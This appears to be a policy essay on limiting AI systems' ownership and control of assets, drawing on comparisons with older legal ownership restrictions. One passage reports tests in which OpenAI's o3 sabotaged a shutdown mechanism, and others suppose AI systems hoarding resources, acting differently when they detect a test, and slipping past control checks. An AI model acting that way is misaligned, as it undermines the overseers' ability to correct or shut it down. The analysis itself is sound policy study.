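Copying makes it harder to limit how much property AI systems hold. If the law let each AI system own up to $1 million, a system could make 1,000 copies of itself and control $1 billion. Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems a right to copy themselves because large numbers of cooperating copies could overturn the balance of power that makes peace worthwhile. To enforce that ban, officials would have to detect unauthorised copies, which might be running anywhere in the world.

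Letting AI systems own property could also help companies avoid paying for harm. Suppose a delivery company transfers its driving business to an AI system that owns $50,000, and the system causes a $2 million accident. If only the AI system is liable, the victim cannot recover the other $1.95 million. Several sponsors of exclusion bills want to prevent this. A-corps would reduce the problem only if courts made the owners of underfunded companies pay. Compulsory insurance might be simpler.

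### Narrow bans

Alexander and Caviola take a middle position, favouring narrow bans, such as on AI systems holding bank accounts or trading shares, over a general ban on AI personhood. Narrow bans could restrict some of the main ways AI systems could build up wealth without deciding every future question about their legal status. Legislators could also lift them one at a time.

People can design around narrow bans, as companies did with nonbank banks. A ban on AI systems owning bank accounts would still let an AI system direct a company's account or hold cryptocurrency, unless the ban covered control as well as ownership.

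### Where the two sides disagree

The case for letting AI systems hold property depends on those systems responding to legal incentives. *How to Count AIs* argues that they already adjust to costs and obstacles, and links to a simulation in which language models respond to changing legal penalties. But a model's behaviour can depend heavily on wording. In tests by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when the instruction referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself". Legal penalties might be unreliable too if a small change in an agent's instructions altered how the agent responded to them.

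Even if AI systems responded more reliably to incentives, that would not settle whether they should hold property. *How to Count AIs* predicts that fines would work because an AI system needs resources for almost any goal. For the same reason, the system would want to accumulate more resources, which is what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

The two sides also disagree about whether people could control what AI systems did with their gains. Salib and Goldstein accept that property would be dangerous if it helped an AI system become so powerful that it neither feared people nor needed them. They would forbid AI systems from improving themselves without supervision, buying weapons or investing in political influence, with penalties based on how much power the violation could bring. To enforce these conduct rules, officials would have to detect violations by systems that may be more capable than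 they are. A ban on ownership would spare officials some of that work, but they would still have to find AI systems that controlled assets through a human owner.

Another disagreement is about which mistake would be easier to correct. Salib and Goldstein think people could take property rights back, because a frightening attack by AI systems would unite the public against them. But if people lost influence gradually, such an event might never happen. The ability to revoke the rights is also in tension with their purpose, which is to keep the peace by giving an AI system something secure to lose. The easier the rights are to revoke, the less reason the system has to trust them.

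A ban is easier to undo, in theory, than a grant of property rights, since a legislature can repeal it. Refusing AI systems property now would therefore keep both options open, but Salib and Goldstein think waiting could be dangerous, because AI systems might become able to fight people before they had any property to lose. They acknowledge that it would probably be hard to know when that point was near.

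## Whether limits on AI asset authority share the features that lasted

### Commercial pressure in 2026

AI agents handled little money in 2026, but the amount was growing quickly. Americans spent a record $15.6 billion online on Cyber Monday, according to Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026). Lichtenberg's *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption* (2026) reports an estimate by the head of the consultancy Accenture Song that agents made less than 1% of purchases on Black Friday and Cyber Monday, and could make 10% in 2027. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) counted 197 times as many agent orders across the fraud-prevention company's network of shops as in the 2025 peak season. Cryptocurrency payment totals overstate how much is actually bought. Ling, Zhou and colleagues' *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (2026) found 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million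 over 280 days on Base, a blockchain where software can pay for online services through a protocol called x402. But 54% of the money went from a wallet to itself or around a closed loop, and the researchers could trace only $187,861 to services they could name. Company treasuries may involve much larger sums. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Help Treasurers Move Faster* (2026) reports that agents are starting to make urgent treasury decisions on their own, but there appears to be no published total for the money involved.

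Firms that delegate these decisions mainly save time. The commodity trader Centalion cut the time spent on trade-finance amendments by 80%, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agent Cuts Centalion’s Trade Finance Amendment Time 80%* (2026). Software developers give an agent an allowance so it can buy data or computing power mid-task without waiting for approval. More than 87% of x402 payments were for less than 10 cents, according to Grigera Naón's *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (2026). Cards are impractical for such small sums because a flat 30-cent fee would take nearly all of a 31-cent payment, according to *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026). Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and Google have joined the foundation behind x402. Stein's *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, found that tools for taking actions, such as editing files or sending money, rose from 27% to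 65% of agents' tool use between November 2024 and February 2026. Much of the evidence on spending comes from companies that profit from agents, and Centalion's saving doesn't show what a typical firm would gain.

### The seven features, for title and for control

A limit on AI asset authority could restrict legal title, practical control, or both. Existing law already keeps AI systems from holding title. It doesn't generally stop a company from letting an AI system control its assets, so the last column of the table scores a hypothetical ban on doing so.

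| Feature | Limit on title | Limit on control |
|---|---|---|
| Organised group gains from the limit | Partly | Partly |
| Excluded party needs a licence | Yes | No |
| A body closes gaps | Partly | No |
| One jurisdiction cannot undo it for others | Partly | No |
| Outsiders can check the test | Yes | No |
| Waiver procedure | No | No |
| Satisfying substitutes | Yes | Yes |

Any company that owns an AI system benefits from the limit on title, because it keeps everything the system earns. If the system could own property, it might keep some of those earnings. But these companies have had little reason to organise, since no American legislature is close to changing the rule, and some might prefer an AI system that owned a little property and was liable for accidents in their place. The same companies would lose from a limit on control. Banks are the most likely to benefit from one, and some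 already stop other companies' agents from moving customers' money.

An AI system would need legal personhood to hold title to assets, and legal personhood is much harder to obtain than a bank charter. To control assets, it needs only a password or a key. In early September 2026, shops had some say over AI agents because most agents bought through checkout systems that the shops had chosen to support. At that time, agents placed only 15% of their orders through shops' ordinary web pages. By late November that share had risen to 80%, according to Forter, after Meta released an agent that fills in the forms as a shopper would.

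Four state legislatures passed laws on whether AI systems can hold title to property before any AI system could plausibly claim it. None of those laws closed the gap for companies run by AI systems. No agency is responsible for finding gaps in limits on AI control of assets. The closest example is a trial in which the UK AI Security Institute worked with Britain's financial authorities to track tools that let AI agents make financial transactions. Stein's data showed which tools developers published and downloaded, but not whether agents used them.

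A state can refuse to treat an AI system as a person whatever other governments do, but it would normally recognize a company formed abroad. In 2026 Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed letting AI agents own and manage their own corporations, according to Pearson's *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*. Such a corporation might be able to own American assets in its own name, and American courts would not have to decide whether its owner was a person. Controlling assets across borders can be even easier than owning them, since an agent running in one country can direct an account in another.

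An official can check title by reading the name on a deed or an account, but control leaves much weaker evidence. Ling and colleagues point out that nothing on a blockchain marks who controls a payment. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, a study by the analytics firm TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) tried to separate agents from ordinary scripts by looking for payers whose small payments varied in size. A permissive version of the test attributed 7.5% of likely purchases to agents, and a strict version only 0.6%. That range may be tolerable in research but would be of little use to a regulator deciding whether a particular account broke the law.

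The limit on AI systems holding title to assets has no waiver procedure, and only a legislature or a court could let them hold it. There is also no waiver procedure for a limit on AI systems controlling assets, because no such limit exists yet.

The main substitute for giving an AI system title to assets is giving it control of assets that someone else owns. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026) argues that it is a mistake to assume agents will need their own money. Ant International, a payments company, has introduced a business account that agents can use under set permissions, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026). If the law limited control, companies would have a substitute for that too, because they could employ someone to approve whatever their agents decided.

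Neither limit scores "yes" for an organised defender or for a body that closes gaps, the two features that separated the restrictions that lasted from those that failed. But the limit on title faces little commercial pressure, much like the airline limit in 2019, because firms can get what they want without challenging it. It could last for decades while AI systems directed more and more wealth. A limit on control would face that pressure directly, and its scores nearly match those of the rule against perpetuities, the weakest of the eight older restrictions. The only difference is that banks have a partial interest in keeping a limit on control.

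### When insiders want to delegate

The older limits mostly protected insiders from outsiders who wanted to enter their business. A community banker, for example, would have lost business to Wal-Mart's bank and gained nothing in return. But a firm whose rival hands its treasury to an AI agent can use an AI agent for its own treasury too, which is usually cheaper than lobbying for a ban.

Suppose two wholesalers each spend $500,000 a year on treasury staff and could replace them with an AI agent for $100,000. The first to delegate saves $400,000 a year and can cut its prices. The second must then delegate too or risk losing customers. Once both delegate, competition may force them to pass most of the savings on to customers, leaving neither much better off. Both might have accepted a ban on delegating at the start. But each would have done best by evading the ban while its rival obeyed, so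 neither could be relied on to defend it.

Some insiders, such as securities firms and doctors, also gained from escaping the older limits, so the contrast with those limits shouldn't be overstated. The restrictions that protected these insiders failed, which is a bad sign for a limit on AI control. Lawyers could also have sold stakes in their firms, but most of the organised profession kept defending its rule against such sales, perhaps partly because a sale pays only the partners who sell, while investor-owned competitors threaten other lawyers.

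Delegation to AI systems might divide firms in a similar way if large companies gained much more from it than small ones. Small firms could then defend the limits, as community banks did against Wal-Mart. But small firms can rent agents too, and those that could never afford treasury specialists may gain more than large companies do. It is too early to say which group will gain more overall.

The claim that nearly every firm will gain is also a forecast. Retailers spent 2026 preparing their sites for AI agents, but only 23% of adults trusted generative AI to handle their transactions (Wahba, 2026, *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*). Businesses that sell human judgment, such as firms that manage other companies' cash, could lose customers.

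Some insiders do want to limit other companies' agents. A bank that turns away outside agents has a strong incentive to offer customers its own. This is much closer to the old pattern, and a law restricting outside agents could attract wealthy defenders. But it would determine whose AI systems controlled the money without reducing the amount they controlled.

### Who might defend a limit

Banks have done the most so far to limit AI agents' authority over assets. In October 2026, four of the biggest American banks were letting outside agents see customers' accounts but not move money on their own, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). One likely reason is fraud. *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026) reports two industry leaders' view that banks had not designed their fraud and identity controls for software acting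 as the customer. The risk of fraud is a reason to wait for better controls, and a bank can change its policy without anyone else's approval. Other financial companies are already competing for the business. Visa's *Agentic Payments from the Ground Up* describes plans to support agents whether they pay by card or in stablecoins.

Pearson suggests requiring AI agents to have insurance before they take risky actions, as drivers must before using a car. Insurers would probably prefer this kind of rule to a ban, because they could collect premiums only if the law allowed agents to act. They could become strong defenders of conditions on AI asset authority while opposing a ban, but they don't appear to have campaigned for either kind of rule.

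Unions, seeking to protect jobs, helped defeat two attempts to loosen the airline ownership limit. A rule requiring a person to approve large payments would also preserve some work, but unions have not been prominent in the debate over the AI exclusion laws, whose sponsors have talked mostly about liability and religion. Unions may consider job losses more urgent than who controls a company's cash.

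Ownership restrictions have lasted longer in the professions, and longest in law. Lawyers' rules already keep AI systems from owning most American law firms, but such rules protect only particular kinds of work. A corporate treasurer needs no licence, so no body like the bar can discipline one who leaves every decision to an AI agent.

Religious belief has motivated several sponsors of exclusion bills. Alexander and Caviola report that Thaddeus Claggett, who introduced Ohio's bill, has invoked the doctrine that only humans are made in the image of God. This doctrine gives legislators a reason to oppose AI personhood even if nobody profits from the ban. It gives them less reason to limit AI control of assets, since software can move a company's cash between accounts without being a legal person. The motives of individual legislators also don't show that churches would pay for a long campaign.

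Voters' distrust of AI agents could help limits on them survive, but that distrust may fade. Wahba reports that 54% of adults had already used AI for at least one shopping task. People who won't let an agent spend their own money also may not care whether a company lets an agent spend the company's money. North Dakotans kept their pharmacy law partly because they could see what a local pharmacy did for them, but few people see what a corporate treasury does.

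Central bankers may have a more persuasive public argument. The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, warned that AI treasury agents trained on similar models could create "herd behavior", according to PYMNTS's *What Happens When 10,000 Treasury Agents Make the Same Decision?* (2026). If thousands of companies' agents judged the same bank unsafe on the same morning, their withdrawals could cause it to fail. This harm depends on who controls the money, so it would arise even if AI systems owned none of it.

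Yandle distinguishes between "Baptists", who support a rule on moral grounds, and "bootleggers", who profit from it. The limit on AI systems holding title to assets has Baptists but few committed bootleggers. Banks have a temporary interest in limiting AI control of assets, and central bankers have a good argument for doing so, but neither group has asked for a general ban.

### A director who signs everything

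A food importer holds $40 million in cash. An AI agent decides how much to keep in each bank, which short-term bonds to buy and when to exchange currencies. The company's sole director and shareholder signs whatever the agent proposes. Would any of the tests from the older restrictions catch this arrangement?

A 25% voting threshold would not detect the AI agent's influence, which comes from the director's habit of agreeing with the agent. The company's share register shows that the director has 100% of the votes and the agent has none, so lowering the threshold to 5% or 1% would make no difference. The test is precise and easy to apply, but it measures only influence that comes from shares.

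The airline test of actual control comes much closer, because it depends on who makes the decisions. An official could start with the approval log, which shows that in one year the agent proposed 1,200 transactions and the director approved all of them, usually within ten seconds. That suggests the agent is making the decisions, but a careful director with an excellent agent might also approve nearly everything.

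The agent's mistakes are better evidence. Suppose six of its proposals broke the company's written limit on how much to keep in one bank, and the director signed those too. A director with an even chance of catching each mistake would miss all six only one time in 64. The official would also need to know who could change the agent's instructions. If its developer could, the developer's staff might be in control.

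Even with this evidence, the law would have to specify whether an unused power to refuse counts as control. Under the reasoning in the Department of Transportation's 2006 airline plan, the importer would pass because the director could stop signing at any time. Banking law is stricter because the potential for manipulation is enough to establish control, and an agent whose every proposal becomes a transaction has considerable potential to manipulate.

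The lawyers' test, whether the person responsible exercises independent judgment, describes the problem best, because the director exercises none. An official could check this by asking the director to explain a sample of transactions, or by looking for notes made before the agent's proposal arrived. But some versions of the lawyers' rule, read narrowly, cover only an outsider with a right to direct the professional's judgment, and the agent has no such right. The penalty is also a problem, because it is the loss of a professional licence, which most company directors don't have.

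### Three ways around the tests

The importer's lawyers now look for ways to avoid an investigation. The table shows how each test would apply to the original arrangement and to three workarounds that companies have used against older restrictions.

| Arrangement | 25% of votes | Actual control | Independent judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The director signs whatever the agent proposes | Misses it | Catches it if an unused power to refuse is not enough | Catches it if directors owe such a duty |
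| A services company runs the agent for a fee | Misses it | Catches it with records from both companies | Probably misses it |
| The company moves to a friendlier jurisdiction | Misses it | Catches it only if the test applies where the assets are | Misses it if the new jurisdiction imposes no such duty |
| A contract binds the company to the agent's decisions | Misses it | Catches it most easily | Catches it |

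The first workaround copies the management companies that serve doctors and lawyers. The importer pays a services company $150,000 a year to run its treasury, and that company runs the agent. The director now signs one general instruction a month instead of a hundred specific ones. The approval log is shorter, and the useful records belong to another business. Companies have long hired people to manage their cash, so a legislature could hardly ban the contract. It could apply the control test to whoever can instruct the importer's bank, whichever company employs them.

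The importer's second option is to re-form in a jurisdiction that allows AI managers, if Argentina's proposal or Delaware's becomes law. Pearson notes that companies have needed teams of lawyers to find the most favourable location, but that a sufficiently sophisticated AI system would find this trivial. A limit that applied only to locally formed companies would stop applying to the importer as soon as it moved. Airline law deals with this problem by examining the owner of any company that wants an American certificate. A limit on AI control could similarly apply to anyone who wanted to direct an account at an American bank, though it would not cover money that the importer kept abroad.

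Finally, the importer could sign a ten-year contract with the agent's developer, promising to carry out every decision the agent makes and to pay $5 million if it refuses. This wouldn't change anyone's shareholding, but it is the easiest of the four arrangements to catch with a control test, because the contract is written evidence that the director can't freely say no. The Department of Transportation treated unusual lease terms as a sign of foreign control at Discovery Airlines for much the same reason.

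The informal arrangement is therefore harder to detect than the contractual one. Investors needed contracts because they could not rely on a doctor or an airline to do what they wanted without one. An AI agent may not need a contract if the director finds it easier to agree with it. Some directors will also have a financial reason to agree. Pearson points out that an agent could pay a person to open an account for it, using that person as a legal and financial shield.

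### What a durable limit would contain

It is simplest to check who controls an asset when the asset enters the regulated financial system. A bank could ask every business customer whether an AI system will be able to move its money, and require the name of a person responsible for that system. Banks already check who their customers are, and the GENIUS Act requires stablecoin issuers to do the same, according to Gibson Dunn's *The GENIUS Act* (2025). Hodge found that 99.6% of the money in x402 payments moved in a single stablecoin, USDC, which makes its issuer a convenient point of control for regulators.

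The cost of checks depends on whether officials check wallets, the people who fund them, or individual payments. Ling and colleagues counted 491,587 paying wallets on Base. A $20 identity check on each would have cost $9.8 million, or 22% of everything those wallets spent. Checking the people who fund the wallets would be much cheaper, since one operator can control many of them. Checking individual payments would be impractical for sums of a few cents, and Hodge notes that agent payments fall below nearly every value threshold that might trigger a review. Regulators would also have to keep up with several payment systems, since four major standards had emerged within a year, according to Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on agentic payments and the emerging regulatory landscape* (2026).

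The main objection to a check is that people with something to hide could evade it by lying to the bank or keeping cryptocurrency in a private wallet. Gibson Dunn notes that the GENIUS Act leaves such wallets unregulated. Pearson accepts that registration would mostly reach agents already inclined to obey the law, but still thinks it worthwhile if every compliant business refuses to deal with unregistered agents. An agent can't do much with money that it can't exchange for computing power. But if the requirements were too expensive, they would also push ordinary businesses towards the unregulated alternatives.

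A check would find only what customers disclosed, so the limit would also need a test of actual control. The Federal Reserve's rules are a useful model because they presume control when certain facts are present. A regulator could presume that an AI system controls a company's money if the system can move more than a set amount without approval, or if the person who approves its proposals has accepted every one for a year. The company could then try to prove otherwise.

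Such a test would be expensive to apply. Investigating just one in a thousand of Delaware's registered businesses would mean nearly 2,300 cases, each with its own logs and contracts. Companies could also learn to fake disagreement by rejecting a few trivial proposals each month. More seriously, following a reliable agent may be good management. If the agent makes fewer mistakes than the director, a rule that rewards the director for overruling it will make the company worse off. Supporters of the test would have to argue that keeping people in charge is worth some bad decisions.

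Somebody must then deal with the arrangements that the test misses. Congress did this for banks, but it took fourteen years to close the first large gap, whereas agents' buying habits changed in less than three months. An agency with discretion to extend the limit could act faster, but the FCC and the Federal Reserve used the same kind of discretion to loosen the restrictions they administered. To prevent this, a statute could let the agency extend the limit to new arrangements on its own but require a vote of the legislature to relax it. Congress did something similar when it wrote actual control into the airline statute.

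A one-way power would make mistakes hard to correct. An agency that extended the limit to harmless software, such as a program that pays electricity bills, might have to wait years for legislators to undo the error. It might also extend the limit mainly to please whichever companies lobbied it hardest, as Stigler would expect.

The three restrictions that held give less support for a waiver procedure, since none of them had a full one. The argument for a waiver is that a ban without exceptions would block some very useful applications, and legislators might repeal the whole ban to allow them, as Britain did with its broadcasting restriction. The GENIUS Act's waiver for public companies outside finance is a demanding model, because it requires a unanimous vote from a committee that can make most other decisions by a two-thirds majority. A waiver for AI control could also expire after a few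 years. It could be unavailable to companies that act first and apply later, since KLM, Fox and Citigroup all benefited from officials' reluctance to undo a completed deal.

Applying for a waiver takes time and money, which large companies can spare more easily than small ones. An exclusive waiver would be valuable, so its holder would have a reason to oppose waivers for others. A single committee that grants waivers freely could also turn the limit into a permit requirement, as happened to the broadcasting benchmark.

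Each of the surviving restrictions had an organised defender, which none of these four parts would supply. A legislature could try to create one by requiring a licensed human controller for every large account that an AI system manages. The controllers would earn fees from the limit and would probably form an association to protect it. Colorado's law on legal fees suggests another method, since it lets competing law firms sue over violations. Either method would raise business costs, and the controllers might sign whatever the AI system proposed, as the importer's director did.

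### Limits that outlast their reasons

A limit that people are paid to defend could survive long after it stopped being useful, as the airline restriction has outlived some of its original purposes. Nobody knows whether AI systems will prove trustworthy with money, or whether giving them property would make people safer. A legislature that built a durable limit now would be acting on a guess, and would make the limit harder to change if later evidence showed the guess was wrong.

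Alexander and Caviola object that the exclusion laws could lock in decisions that people later regret. This objection is stronger against a limit designed to last. The current laws have few wealthy supporters and restrict nothing that companies urgently want, so a legislature that changed its mind could probably repeal them. A limit that supported a profession of licensed controllers would be much harder to remove. If some AI systems turned out to be conscious, the ones the limit wronged would also be unable to vote.

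Waivers could provide some of the missing evidence. Alexander and Caviola suggest trying narrow forms of legal status on a small scale, and a regulator could similarly let a few companies give an AI system full control of a capped sum, then publish what happened. The results would be hard to interpret because an AI system that behaved well with $1 million might behave differently with $1 billion, especially if it could tell that the first sum was a test.

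Another remedy is an expiry date. California's and Colorado's restrictions on law-firm investment both lapse unless legislators extend them. But an expiry date gives opponents the advantage that existing laws usually have, because they only have to block renewal instead of winning a vote for repeal. If the limit lasted ten years, the renewal vote might come when companies run by AI systems could spend heavily to influence it. A limit of two or three years would let legislators reconsider while those companies still had little to spend, but supporters would have to win a new vote every few years.
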